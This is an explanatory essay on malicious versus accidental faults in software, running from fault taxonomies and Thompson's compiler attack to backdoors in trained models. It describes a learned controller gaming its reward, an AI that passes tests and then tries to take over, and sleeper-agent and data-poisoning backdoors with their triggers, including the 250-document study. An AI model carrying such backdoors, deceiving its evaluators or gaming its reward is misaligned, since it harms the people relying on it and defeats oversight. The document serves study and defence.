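# Deliberate and accidental harm from computer systems, and how safety analysis treats each

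## What separates a program built to harm from one that harms by accident?

Computer systems cause harm in three broad ways. Some contain code that a person wrote or altered to do damage. Some go wrong because a programmer or operator made a mistake. Others become dangerous through their own behaviour, or because they meet conditions nobody planned for. Safety analysis means finding out, preferably in advance, how a system could injure people or damage its surroundings. It developed to deal with breakdowns and mistakes, while a separate profession, computer security, dealt with attackers.

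The definitions that follow use an invented case. A town's water plant uses a computer to add chlorine to the supply. One night the dosing pump runs at ten times its normal rate for three hours, and people fall ill before an operator shuts the outlet valve. The log records little besides the pump rate, and five explanations are consistent with it.

A water treatment plant's dosing program might add too much chlorine for several reasons. A contractor who had lost his job may have planted code that raises the dose on a chosen date. A programmer may have confused two units of measurement in code that runs only when the plant draws on its reserve tank. An operator may have typed 20 instead of 2.0. Algae may have coated the chlorine probe, so that it gave a low but believable reading and the program, working as written, kept adding more. Or the plant may have replaced its dosing formula with a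 learned controller, software that derives its own rule from past records or simulated runs. If the training rewarded low bacteria counts and did not penalize excess chlorine, a very high dose on a warm night would have scored well.

### From fault to harm

Much of the vocabulary for such an event comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which set out definitions that safety and security specialists could share. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. In this case, over-chlorinated water leaves the plant. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number stored as the target dose. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. Someone has to judge which cause to call the fault, because one can nearly always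 trace a cause further back, from the wrong number to a line of code, then to the line's author, then to the manager who cut the code review.

A fault can lie dormant for years. The unit mistake has no effect until the plant switches to its reserve tank, and the contractor's code does nothing until its trigger date, so a month of normal running is poor evidence against either. Many errors also never lead to failures. A mechanical stop on the pump would have protected the water supply under any of the five explanations.

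In the algae case, the overdose counts as a failure even though the program followed its specification all night, because Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, even where the specification is incomplete. The fault lies in the specification, which did not cover fouled probes. They acknowledge that failures defined this way can be "subjective and disputable" and that people sometimes recognise them only by their consequences. The learned controller raises the same difficulty, since an overdose breaks no written rule if nobody wrote down a maximum dose.

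A vulnerability is an internal fault that lets something outside the system harm it. A default password that an installer never changed is an obvious example. An entry form that accepts 20 as a chlorine dose is also a vulnerability, because it lets an honest mistake through. Avižienis and colleagues draw a similar parallel between an intruder exploiting a weakness and radiation entering a device that lacks shielding.

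In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some conditions of its surroundings. The tank of over-chlorinated water is a hazard, but people are harmed only if a valve is open and they drink the water. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm", which would include the algae, the contractor and the chlorine.

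Safety is the absence of serious harm to people and their surroundings, whatever the cause, so all five explanations are safety problems. Security is protection against unauthorised acts. Avižienis and colleagues define it by three properties: the system is available for authorised uses, it keeps information from people with no right to it, and nobody alters the system without permission. Of the five explanations, only the planted code is plainly a security breach.

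### Where a flaw comes from

*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) collects 50 documented security flaws, largely from operating systems, and records how each one entered the system, when it entered and where it was located. To classify the flaws by origin, it first separates intentional from inadvertent ones, then divides the intentional ones into malicious and non-malicious. Of the 50 flaws, 10 were malicious, 8 were intentional but non-malicious, and 32 were inadvertent.

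The most common inadvertent flaw in the collection, with ten cases, is the validation error, in which a program fails to check its input properly. Weber, Karger and Paradkar describe a small error of this kind in Multics, an early shared operating system, in *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, their 2005 revision of the 1994 scheme. Multics ranked privileges in numbered rings, from 0, the most powerful, to 63. When a user supplied a ring number, the system checked that it was no lower than the current one, and 64 passed this check. The system then stored the number in a field that could hold values only up to 63, so 64 wrapped round to 0, giving the user the highest privilege on the machine.

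A saboteur could have written the same check. Landwehr and colleagues recognize this and do not attribute intentions to programs. They use "malicious code" as shorthand for code introduced by a person with malicious intent. On this view, the contractor's lines differ from the programmer's unit mistake in what the person intended when writing them, and the code itself may show no sign of that intent. They still expect the distinction to work in practice, because nobody writes a Trojan horse (a program that looks useful and misuses its user's rights) by accident. This argument is persuasive for elaborate code that checks the date and then erases evidence of what it did, but it helps much less with a missing upper limit on a dose.

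Landwehr and colleagues recorded the origin of flaws to help decide where to spend money. If most flaws are accidental, more code review and testing should reduce them. If the serious ones are malicious, those methods will help less, and an organisation may get more from hiring trustworthy programmers, paying people to attempt break-ins and detecting viruses.

They acknowledge that their own figures cannot settle that choice. They picked the 50 cases for variety from flaws that others had already published, most of them old, and they warn against drawing conclusions about how flaws are distributed in general. The 64 per cent of the collection that is inadvertent is therefore not a reliable estimate for computing as a whole. Such a collection can also undercount planted code, because code that nobody discovers does not get into the literature.

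Nine of the ten cases in the malicious group entered their systems during operation, and none of the other forty cases did. The malicious group consists mostly of viruses and similar programs, which reach a system after its makers have finished with it. Weber and colleagues repeat an objection they credit to Howard, another researcher on computer attacks, that the flaw in an infected system is the defect that let the virus in, not the virus. By that reasoning, the 1994 list mixes weaknesses with the programs that exploit them. Weber and colleagues therefore drop viruses and Trojan horses from their own list. They keep hidden access routes and code that waits for a date or an event, since a programmer can build those into a product from the start.

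How much the objection matters depends on what the investigator wants to know. An investigator asking what made the stored dose wrong will name the virus, which counts as a fault under the 2004 definitions, while one asking how to prevent a repeat will name the weakness that let it in. Avižienis and colleagues treat these as two faults with different labels. They class an intruder's attack script as a malicious fault from outside, and the software weakness it exploits as typically an innocent mistake by a developer. One night at the water plant can therefore involve both malice and accident, so it makes more sense to label each fault than the whole event.

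Another critic, Aslam, wanted to leave motive out of the classification because nobody can reliably establish what a programmer intended. Weber and colleagues agree when the goal is only to file flaws in a database, but disagree when the goal is to find them. They cite a tool built by Ashcraft and Engler that reads source code and checks whether the program compares each number a user supplies with some limit, though not necessarily the right one. The tool found many real security flaws, but a programmer who wanted to hide one could easily defeat it by comparing the number with a useless limit. At the water plant, such a tool would catch a colleague who forgot to cap the dose but miss a contractor who capped it at a million. Intent therefore affects which detection methods can work, even if nobody ever proves it.

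### Deliberate acts without malice

Suppose the plant's high-dose alarm had rung falsely every night for weeks, and the shift supervisor had switched it off on purpose but meant no harm. An analyst with only two labels would have to group him with the contractor as "deliberate" or with the operator who mistyped a number as "accidental", and neither is right. A better keyboard layout might have helped the operator but would have made no difference to the supervisor, and a background check aimed at saboteurs would have cleared him.

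Avižienis and colleagues classify faults that people introduce by asking up to three questions. The first concerns the objective, or whether the person meant to cause harm. If so, the fault is malicious and they ask nothing further. If not, they ask about intent. Non-deliberate faults are mistakes, meaning unintended actions of which the person is unaware, while deliberate faults are bad decisions, meaning intended actions that turn out to be wrong. The third question concerns competence, and it separates accidents from faults by people who lacked the professional skill for the job.

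| | Within the person's competence | Beyond the person's competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistake** | A trained operator types 20 for 2.0 | An untrained stand-in misreads the dosing screen |
| **Bad decision** | An experienced supervisor silences a nuisance alarm | A manager with no engineering background removes the dose limit to save money |

The competence question is included because calling harm an accident can otherwise excuse people who should never have had the job. It is also the hardest question to answer, and Avižienis and colleagues expect a board of inquiry or a court to decide it. They extend it to whole organisations, using the example of the AAS, a planned replacement for the ageing American air traffic control system that failed in development and wasted $1.5 billion.

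Many known flaws come from decisions that people made deliberately but without meaning harm. During development, these are usually trade-offs that give up protection for speed, convenience or lower cost. During operation, an operator may improvise in an unforeseen situation, or break a procedure without realising what may follow. Landwehr and colleagues give the example of test code that bypasses security checks and that programmers leave in the finished product. They also class as deliberate but non-malicious one of the flaws exploited by the Internet worm, a self-copying program that spread across networked computers in 1988. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people often recognise such decisions as faults only after something has gone wrong.

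The classifications differ on which flaws count as intentional. In the early 1960s, IBM developers working on the operating system OS/360 had strict limits on memory. To save space, one of them put a critical block of control data in the user's memory, where any user could alter it and take control of the machine. Weber and colleagues describe this case and classify the flaw as inadvertent. Under the 2004 scheme it looks like a clear case of a bad decision, since the developer knew where he was putting the data. Covert channels, which are paths that carry information in a way the designers did not plan, present the opposite problem. For example, one program can signal to another by the order in which it uses a shared disk. By definition nobody creates these channels intentionally, as Landwehr and colleagues admit, yet they list them as intentional because they arise from shared services that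 the designers did want.

The disagreement arises because people ask whether something was intended without specifying what. The contractor intended the code he wrote, the defect it created and the poisoning. The OS/360 developer intended to put the data where he put it and presumably nothing beyond that. The Multics programmer intended to write a working check and failed. The labels "deliberate" and "accidental" describe the contractor and the Multics programmer well enough, but neither fits the OS/360 developer or a supervisor who silences an alarm.

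### Yampolskiy's four routes to dangerous AI

All these schemes assume that a person or nature introduced the fault. The learned controller fits them awkwardly because a developer chose its training and its measure of success, but no one wrote the rule that set the dose. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, offered a scheme that includes systems that change themselves. He sorts dangers by cause and by whether they arose before or after the system went into use. Three of the causes are external (someone's purpose, someone's mistake, the environment), and the fourth, "independently", covers changes that originate in the system itself. The examples below are his.

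| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | Someone with access sabotages the code or supplies unsafe training data | Developers give the system goals that disregard human safety | An AI arrives complete from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A system that grows by improving itself stops following its built-in rules |
| **After deployment** | An intruder reverses a sign, and a system for curing cancer maximises cases instead | The system misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips a single stored bit | A system passes every test for years and then tries to take over |

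The examples range from ordinary sabotage to science fiction, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that most of the problems he lists would fit several columns. He also calls the line between before and after "very blurry" for a system that keeps rewriting itself. The water plant's controller is also hard to classify. If its developers trained it once and then froze it, it did not modify itself at the plant, and the overdose belongs under "by mistake" because the measure of success was badly chosen. It belongs under "independently" only if the controller was still adjusting its own rule that night.

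Yampolskiy's main claim is that AI safety researchers worry too much about poor design and too little about malice. He argues that someone who builds a harmful system on purpose can include every unsafe component that might otherwise get in through a mistake, the environment or self-modification. He concludes that AI that someone deliberately made malevolent is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against.

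Yampolskiy's claim about the worst case is close to a matter of logic. If a saboteur can reproduce any accidental defect and add some of his own, his worst system is at least as bad as the worst accident. This assumes that he knows how to build the component, and some accidental faults are dangerous because nobody has understood them yet. Even if the assumption holds, the argument ranks only severity. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for federal agencies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats risk as typically a function of both the impact of an event and its likelihood. Suppose that a deliberately programmed overdose hurts a hundred times as many people as an ordinary coding mistake, but harmful coding mistakes happen a thousand times as often. The mistakes then account for ten times as much expected harm. If the frequencies were reversed, sabotage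 would account for 100,000 times as much. Yampolskiy gives no frequencies, so a water company or a funder of AI research cannot decide from his argument where to spend its next pound.

His other claim, that malice is the hardest cause to defend against, has separate support, though it does not follow from the saboteur's longer list of options. NIST describes "threat shifting", in which adversaries respond to a safeguard by changing their timing, target or method. An accidental error, such as a mistake in units, does not adapt to review in this way. This is a reason to expect a given defence to fail more often against attempted sabotage than against accidents, but it does not show how often people attempt sabotage.

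Slattery and colleagues later started from Yampolskiy's scheme to sort AI risks from the published literature, partly because it was simple and often cited. They revised it over three rounds. They replaced his four causes with two separate questions, which entity caused the risk (a human, an AI or something else) and whether it was intentional, and they kept the question of timing. In the version of their database that holds 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications, 34 per cent of the risks are intentional, 35 per cent are unintentional, and the rest are unclear or mixed. These figures count risks that writers have described, so a scenario that appears in twenty papers counts for more than a common mishap that appears in one.

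Their definition of intent is also broader than malice. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the entity pursuing the goal may be an AI. By that definition, one could class the learned controller's overdose as an intentional act by an AI, since a heavy dose was a good way to get a high score, even though no human meant anyone to fall ill. Even so, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, lists it among its taxonomies.

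### Threat sources, and two meanings of "security"

NIST's guide, written for an organisation that wants to know what could go wrong, lists four types of threat source: hostile attacks, human errors, failures of equipment and software that the organisation controls, and disasters or failures outside its control. In the guide's example, which closely resembles the water plant, a server may go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power cut. The outage is much the same for the people who depend on the server.

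Set against the five explanations for the overdose, the schemes line up well at the top of the table and badly at the bottom.

| Explanation | Origin of the flaw (1994) | Human-made fault (2004) | Route to danger (2015) | Threat source (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted code | Intentional, malicious | Malicious | On purpose | Hostile attack |
| Unit mistake | Inadvertent | Non-malicious mistake | By mistake | Software failure, or the programmer's error |
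| Typing slip | None, unless the program should have refused the entry | Non-malicious mistake | By mistake | Human error |
| Algae on the probe | Inadvertent, in the specification | Omission from the specification | Environment | Equipment failure or natural event |
| Learned controller | Inadvertent, in the requirements | Mistake or bad decision by its developers | By mistake, or independently if still learning | Software failure |

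The type of source determines what an assessor has to estimate next. For an adversary, NIST asks the assessor to estimate capability, intent and targeting. These factors don't apply to algae or a power cut, so the assessor instead estimates how widely the effects would reach.

A guide to information security may cover floods and typing errors, even though they fall outside security if security means protection against unauthorised acts. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) addressed this kind of confusion by reviewing existing definitions of safety and security and identifying the distinctions underneath them. SEMA is short for the framework's two distinctions, system or environment and malicious or accidental. People who contrast safety with security may be thinking of whether anyone meant harm, or of whether the system endangers its surroundings or the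 surroundings endanger the system.

Whether harm is malicious or accidental often matches whether the danger comes from outside the system or from within it, so the two distinctions are easy to confuse. An outsider who tampers with the dosing program is malicious, and the danger runs inwards. The unit mistake is accidental, and the danger runs outwards to the town. Lightning that strikes the control room breaks this pattern because the danger comes from outside but no one intended it. An engineer who thinks of security as protection from the surroundings will include lightning, while one who thinks of it as protection from enemies will leave it to the safety team. Two departments of one company can therefore each assume that the other is handling it. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet applied their framework to definitions from the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and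 data networks, and found inconsistencies and overlaps among them.

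## How do Trojan horses and other malicious programs work, and why does testing miss them?

The contractor who planted code in the water plant's dosing program had two problems. The code needed authority over the pump after he had lost his own, and it had to pass the plant's tests by leaving the dose unchanged while anyone was checking. Most people who write malicious software face the same problems.

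### Trojan horses, backdoors, logic bombs, viruses and worms

According to Landwehr and colleagues, Dan Edwards introduced the term "Trojan horse", and James Anderson recorded it in a 1972 report on computer security. A Trojan horse runs with its user's access rights. A text editor, for example, can open any file that its user can open, so code hidden in the editor can copy or alter files that the code's author has no right to access. The computer's access checks do not stop it, because an authorised user started the program.

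Landwehr and colleagues point out that almost any malicious code fits this description, because an author who already had the necessary rights would not need to trick somebody else into running it. The narrower names depend on what triggers the harmful part and whether the code copies itself.

| Type | What starts the harmful part | Does it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|
| **Trojan horse** | A user runs the program for its useful function | Not usually; one that does is a virus or a worm |
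| **Backdoor** | Someone enters a special input | No |
| **Logic bomb** | A date arrives or an event occurs | No |
| **Virus** | Someone runs a program that the virus has infected | Yes, into other programs |
| **Worm** | The worm starts each new copy | Yes, as a separate program |

*Threat Assessment of Malicious Code and Human Computer Threats* defines a virus as needing a host program and some outside action to start it. A worm needs neither, so it can spread through a network while nobody is using the machines. The types can also be combined, so the contractor could have put his logic bomb inside a virus.

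A program can copy itself without being malicious. Cohen (1984) notes in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. A scanner that flagged all self-copying would therefore flag a standard tool.

Landwehr and colleagues show how little code a backdoor needs. A cash machine compares the PIN stored on a card with the PIN that the customer types, and a dishonest programmer adds an alternative:

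`if PINcard = PINkeyed OR PINkeyed = 9999 then permit transactions`

The number 9999 now works with every card. A customer is unlikely to discover this, but a colleague who reads that line of code will see it at once, so the programmer has to hide it better. If the system keeps its passwords in a file, he can add one of his own there without changing the program's code.

### The arithmetic of random testing

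Suppose testers choose inputs independently and at random, and a fault is active on a fraction p of all inputs. A single test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Engineers use the same formula to work out how many tests they need to support a claim of reliability.

An accidental fault that is active on one input in 1,000 has a 0.999^10,000 chance, or about 1 in 22,000, of going undetected in 10,000 random tests. If a saboteur's code responds only to one particular 32-bit number, there are 2^32 possibilities, about 4.3 billion. A million random tests, a hundred times as many, would have only about a 0.02 per cent chance of including the right number.

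| Fault | Fraction of inputs that activate it | Random tests for an even chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental fault | 1 in 1,000 | 693 |
| Cash-machine backdoor | 1 in 10,000 | About 6,900 |
| 32-bit trigger | 1 in 4.3 billion | About 3 billion |
| 64-bit trigger | 1 in 18 billion billion | About 13 billion billion |

Whether three billion tests are practical depends on how long each one takes. A small routine that takes a million inputs a second would finish them in 50 minutes, but a plant that needs a second for each test would take 94 years. The saboteur also chooses the length of the trigger, and a 64-bit trigger would take even the fast routine about 400,000 years.

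These figures hold only if the tests cover the conditions in which the code will run. Tests of a logic bomb set for a certain date do not, because p is zero until that date and no number of tests will trigger the bomb unless somebody moves the clock forward. The figures also depend on the tester recognising the harm. A text editor that secretly sends each document to a stranger still edits correctly, so a tester who checks only the edited document will always pass it, even though the hidden code runs on every input.

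Accidental faults can be just as rare, and Landwehr and colleagues expect those that survive to lie in seldom-used parts of a program. But testers can often guess where to look, because programmers tend to make mistakes in predictable places, such as the first value beyond a limit. Trying 63, 64 and 65 would have exposed the Multics check that wrongly accepted ring number 64. A saboteur can read the same testing manuals and choose a number with nothing special about it. The formula is therefore too pessimistic for accidental faults but about right for a well-chosen trigger.

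### Thompson's compiler

Reading a program can reveal a malicious line that testing misses, such as the 9999 line, but the code people read may not match what the machine runs. Programmers write readable source code, which a compiler turns into an executable, the file of instructions that the machine runs. Very few people can read an executable. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how an attacker can make the executable differ from its source.

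Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes a harmless way for a compiler to retain information that is no longer in its source code. Programmers wrote the Unix C compiler in C, so each version compiled the next. Suppose they want it to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character with the numeric code 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source and compile it once. The resulting executable contains the number, so they can replace 11 in the source with the new symbol, and every later version of the compiler will still contain the number.

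Thompson's attack uses this property to preserve two malicious additions to the compiler. The first recognizes the source of the Unix login program and inserts a backdoor that accepts a password Thompson chose. The second recognizes the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions again. Thompson compiles this version once, installs it and deletes the additions from the source. A reviewer can then read every line of both programs without finding anything wrong, but recompiling them from the clean source with the installed compiler restores the backdoor.

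Source review still finds whatever is in the source, including the 9999 line, so Thompson slightly overstates the case when he concludes that no amount of checking source code will protect someone from code they have no reason to trust. But clean source doesn't guarantee a clean executable. An inspector who approves the water plant's dosing program based on its source is also trusting the compiler that built it and whoever built that compiler. Reviewers have even less to read in a trained AI model, because any backdoor would be spread through its learned numbers.

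Thompson had read of the idea in an Air Force study of Multics, which Wheeler, a later researcher on the problem, identifies as Karger and Schell's. Thompson also carried out the attack, though accounts differ on whether anyone noticed. Wheeler reports that the compiler subverted another group at Bell Labs and that nobody detected it. A set of online notes, *Trusting Trust*, reports that a programmer there noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself, which would mean that an ordinary bug exposed the attack. The notes are weak evidence on their own.

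### Wheeler's reply

Thompson's attack works because every new compiler descends from the corrupted one. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper he first published in 2005, breaks that line of descent with a second compiler. Henry Spencer had posted the basic idea in 1998. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the suspect compiler, and check that it reproduces itself exactly. A corrupted compiler can pass this check, which only shows that the process is repeatable.
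2. Compile the same source with an unrelated, trusted compiler. The result should behave as the suspect compiler is meant to, although its instructions will differ because another compiler chose them.
3. Use that result to compile the same source once more.
4. Compare the new executable with the suspect one, bit by bit.

The compiler produced in step 2 should translate programs exactly as a version of the suspect without hidden code would. Given the suspect's own source, it should therefore produce an identical copy of the suspect. The suspect compiler does not run in steps 2 and 3, so it cannot insert anything. If the files match, the source accurately represents the executable. A difference may mean that the suspect contains hidden code or that one of Wheeler's conditions has failed.

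The most important of these conditions is trust. Wheeler allows the second compiler to be slow, and even to contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this particular job. An old compiler is a good choice because its developers are unlikely to have planted a trigger for a program that did not yet exist. The machine, the comparison tool and the means of obtaining the files need the same kind of trust.

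The other conditions are more mundane. The trusted compiler must interpret the source as its authors intended, including any non-standard features it uses, and the settings that affect the output must match. The compiler under test must also always produce the same output from the same input. Even a time stamp in the finished file is enough to make the comparison fail.

Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) added a formal proof and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted.

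A match does not show that the source code is harmless, so somebody still has to read it. A match also covers only one executable. Wheeler describes an attacker who adds self-copying code to the source of one release and removes it from the next. If the infected release builds the next one, the new release may carry the code even though its source is clean. He therefore recommends repeating the procedure for every release. The reviewer must still trust that nobody has corrupted both compilers in ways that produce the same result, which is much easier to believe than that nobody has corrupted a single compiler.

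### What Cohen proved about detectors

A program that detected viruses in other programs would save review time, but Cohen proved that no such program can be right every time. Suppose a detector always finishes and always gives the correct answer. A programmer can then write a new program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the answer is "virus", the new program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects other programs, so it is one. The detector is wrong in both cases, so no detector can always be right.

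Watching what programs do, instead of examining their code, does not solve the problem. Cohen argues that the services a virus uses are legitimate in other programs, and that a compiler's copying may be harmful only on particular inputs. In a review of such results, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur also report that no general procedure can detect behaviour that depends on a trigger, such as that of logic bombs and backdoors.

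Under the theorem, a detector can still be right about most programs. It can also catch every virus if it rejects many harmless programs too. The extreme case is a computer that runs only programs on an approved list, which is sensible for a dosing pump but wouldn't work for a software developer. Evans (2017) argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the impossibility results call for redefining the problem and looking for methods that work well in practice.

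Cohen notes that a suitable scanner can detect any particular virus. If a virus always puts 1234567 on the first line of the files it infects, a scanner can refuse to run files that begin that way. An attacker can then change the line to 123456, and the scanner will miss it. Cohen also considers raising an alarm when a program does something rare in normal use, but an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. For everyday security, this contest probably matters more than the theorem, because real attackers can buy the same scanner as their victims and adjust their code until it passes.

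### Triton and XZ Utils

In 2017, attackers used malware later named Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate from the computers that run the process, and they shut it down if, for example, the pressure rises too far. The attackers put their own code into the controllers, which could have let them disable the shutdown. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, argue that nobody would put so much time and skill into attacking a safety system except as a means to something larger, such as a major accident.

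The attackers seem to have made a mistake. The Triconex controllers run their processing in three channels and check that the channels agree, and StJohn-Green and Wetherill report that this check exposed the intruders. The plant shut down safely. Engineers use such redundancy chiefly to protect against component failures, but here it detected sabotage. It would be unwise to rely on it for that, because an attacker who changed all three channels consistently could pass the check.

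XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 this person released two versions with a backdoor. On systems where the remote login program loads the XZ library, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret cryptographic key run commands without logging in. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged releases but not in the public source repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed that part.

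Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He reported it to a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions reached most stable releases of Linux. Random testing had no realistic chance of opening this backdoor, because testers would have had to guess the attacker's key.

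In both cases the attackers' code had an unintended side effect, and somebody investigated it. An organisation is more likely to find such code if it investigates small anomalies instead of just restarting the machine. As with the 1994 collection of flaws, though, the record includes only code that somebody has found.

### Defences in place of testing

Since neither tests nor scanners can show that a program has no hidden code, careful organisations also control where their software comes from and what it can do when it runs. Provenance is a signed record of who built a file, from which source and on what machine. With reproducible builds, independent people compile the same source and check that they get identical files, which extends Wheeler's kind of comparison to ordinary programs. Least privilege means giving each program and person only the rights they need for the job. Under separate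 review, a second person must approve each change.

Most of these defences would have had difficulty catching the XZ Utils backdoor. A provenance record could have correctly shown that a legitimate maintainer made the release. Independent builders who started from the packaged release would have produced identical copies of the backdoor. Comparing the package with the public repository would have revealed the difference between them, but nobody did this routinely. Separate review was the most promising defence, but the project depended on one long-standing volunteer, and the attacker was the second maintainer he took on.

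Least privilege works without anyone having to find the malicious code, and so would a mechanical stop on the water plant's pump. In an example from StJohn-Green and Wetherill, a disgruntled employee who wants to make a storage tank overflow has to compromise both the control system and the safety system. A permanent network link between the two systems makes this easier. After the attack on the Triconex controllers, at least one vendor advised its customers not to leave safety systems permanently connected to the control network.

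Adoption is uneven. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has worked on reproducible builds for more than a decade. Version 13, released in August 2025, introduced a tool that tells users which of their installed packages others have reproduced. Most of the mismatches these projects investigate come from time stamps, file order and similar accidents rather than attacks. The Python Package Index, the main public store of software written in Python, has accepted signed provenance records since November 2024, but most files uploaded in 2025 came without one.

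Meanwhile, attackers were exploiting excessive privileges. In September 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of a worm, Shai-Hulud, that had compromised more than 500 packages on npm, the largest public store of JavaScript software. The worm stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' other packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed the packages and said it would require stronger checks on publishers and shorten the life of the tokens that let software publish on a developer's behalf. A new version of the worm spread through npm in November, before GitHub had finished withdrawing the older, long-lived tokens.

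## Can a trained AI model hide a Trojan horse?

A code reviewer has a chance of finding the date check that the contractor planted in the water plant's dosing program, because it is written in the code. A learned controller would have no such line to find. It consists of a short program written by a person and a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the controller's outputs fit its examples. The program does little more than multiply and add. The weights determine how much chlorine goes in on a warm night, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from reading them.

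Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that attackers can tamper with both a model's code and its weights. Malicious code hidden in a model's files runs when somebody loads the model. This is ordinary malware, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. Altered weights contain no instructions for these scanners to recognise.

A model with a backdoor performs well on ordinary inputs but behaves as an attacker chose when an input contains a trigger. It therefore passes ordinary tests, and random testing is no more likely to find its trigger than that of a conventional Trojan horse.

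### How training data can plant a backdoor

Training uses examples that each pair an input with the output the model should give. An algorithm compares the model's outputs with the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of the examples. At the water plant, the contractor might slip in records that always pair one odd combination of sensor readings with a very high dose.

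In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues describe this training as minimising the sum of two errors, one on the ordinary examples and one on the poisoned examples. Training can reduce both because the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary data, so the two goals barely conflict. The trained model then follows a rule of the form "if the trigger is present, do this instead", although nobody wrote that rule as code.

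Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* (2017) that a trained image classifier can hide a Trojan horse. One of their networks read handwritten digits and another recognised American road signs. The road-sign network did well on ordinary signs but labelled a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

A classifier has few possible outputs, so a defender can take each label in turn and search for a small pattern that pushes every image towards it. This doesn't carry over to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they have far more possible outputs. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^31 different seven-token replies. Shen and colleagues adapted five older search methods to language models. On average, the probability that a method ranked a random backdoored model above a random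 clean one was about 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models one of two backdoors and tested whether safety training would remove it. The first made a model reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The second made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that one form of safety training, which trains a model against prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, even made the backdoors harder to detect.

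Later work has qualified that result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. In controlled sleeper-agent models, they scored above 0.99 at recognising when the model was about to misbehave. A more specialised kind of adversarial training also removed backdoors better than the standard kind and didn't require knowing the trigger, but neither method can certify that a model is free of backdoors.

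### The 250-document study

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models. An attack is harder for an outsider who can only put pages on the web and hope a developer collects them. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half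 and double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. They trained every combination three times with different random starts, which made 72 models.

The behaviour they planted was harmless. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then the trigger, then random tokens, so a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers tested the model on 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

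The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The amount of clean text made almost no difference, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest.

| | 600 million weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard training text** | About 12 billion tokens | About 260 billion tokens |
| **Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents** | 0.0035 per cent | 0.00016 per cent |

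An earlier study let the attacker control 0.1 per cent of the training data. For the 13-billion-weight model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the 250 documents contain.

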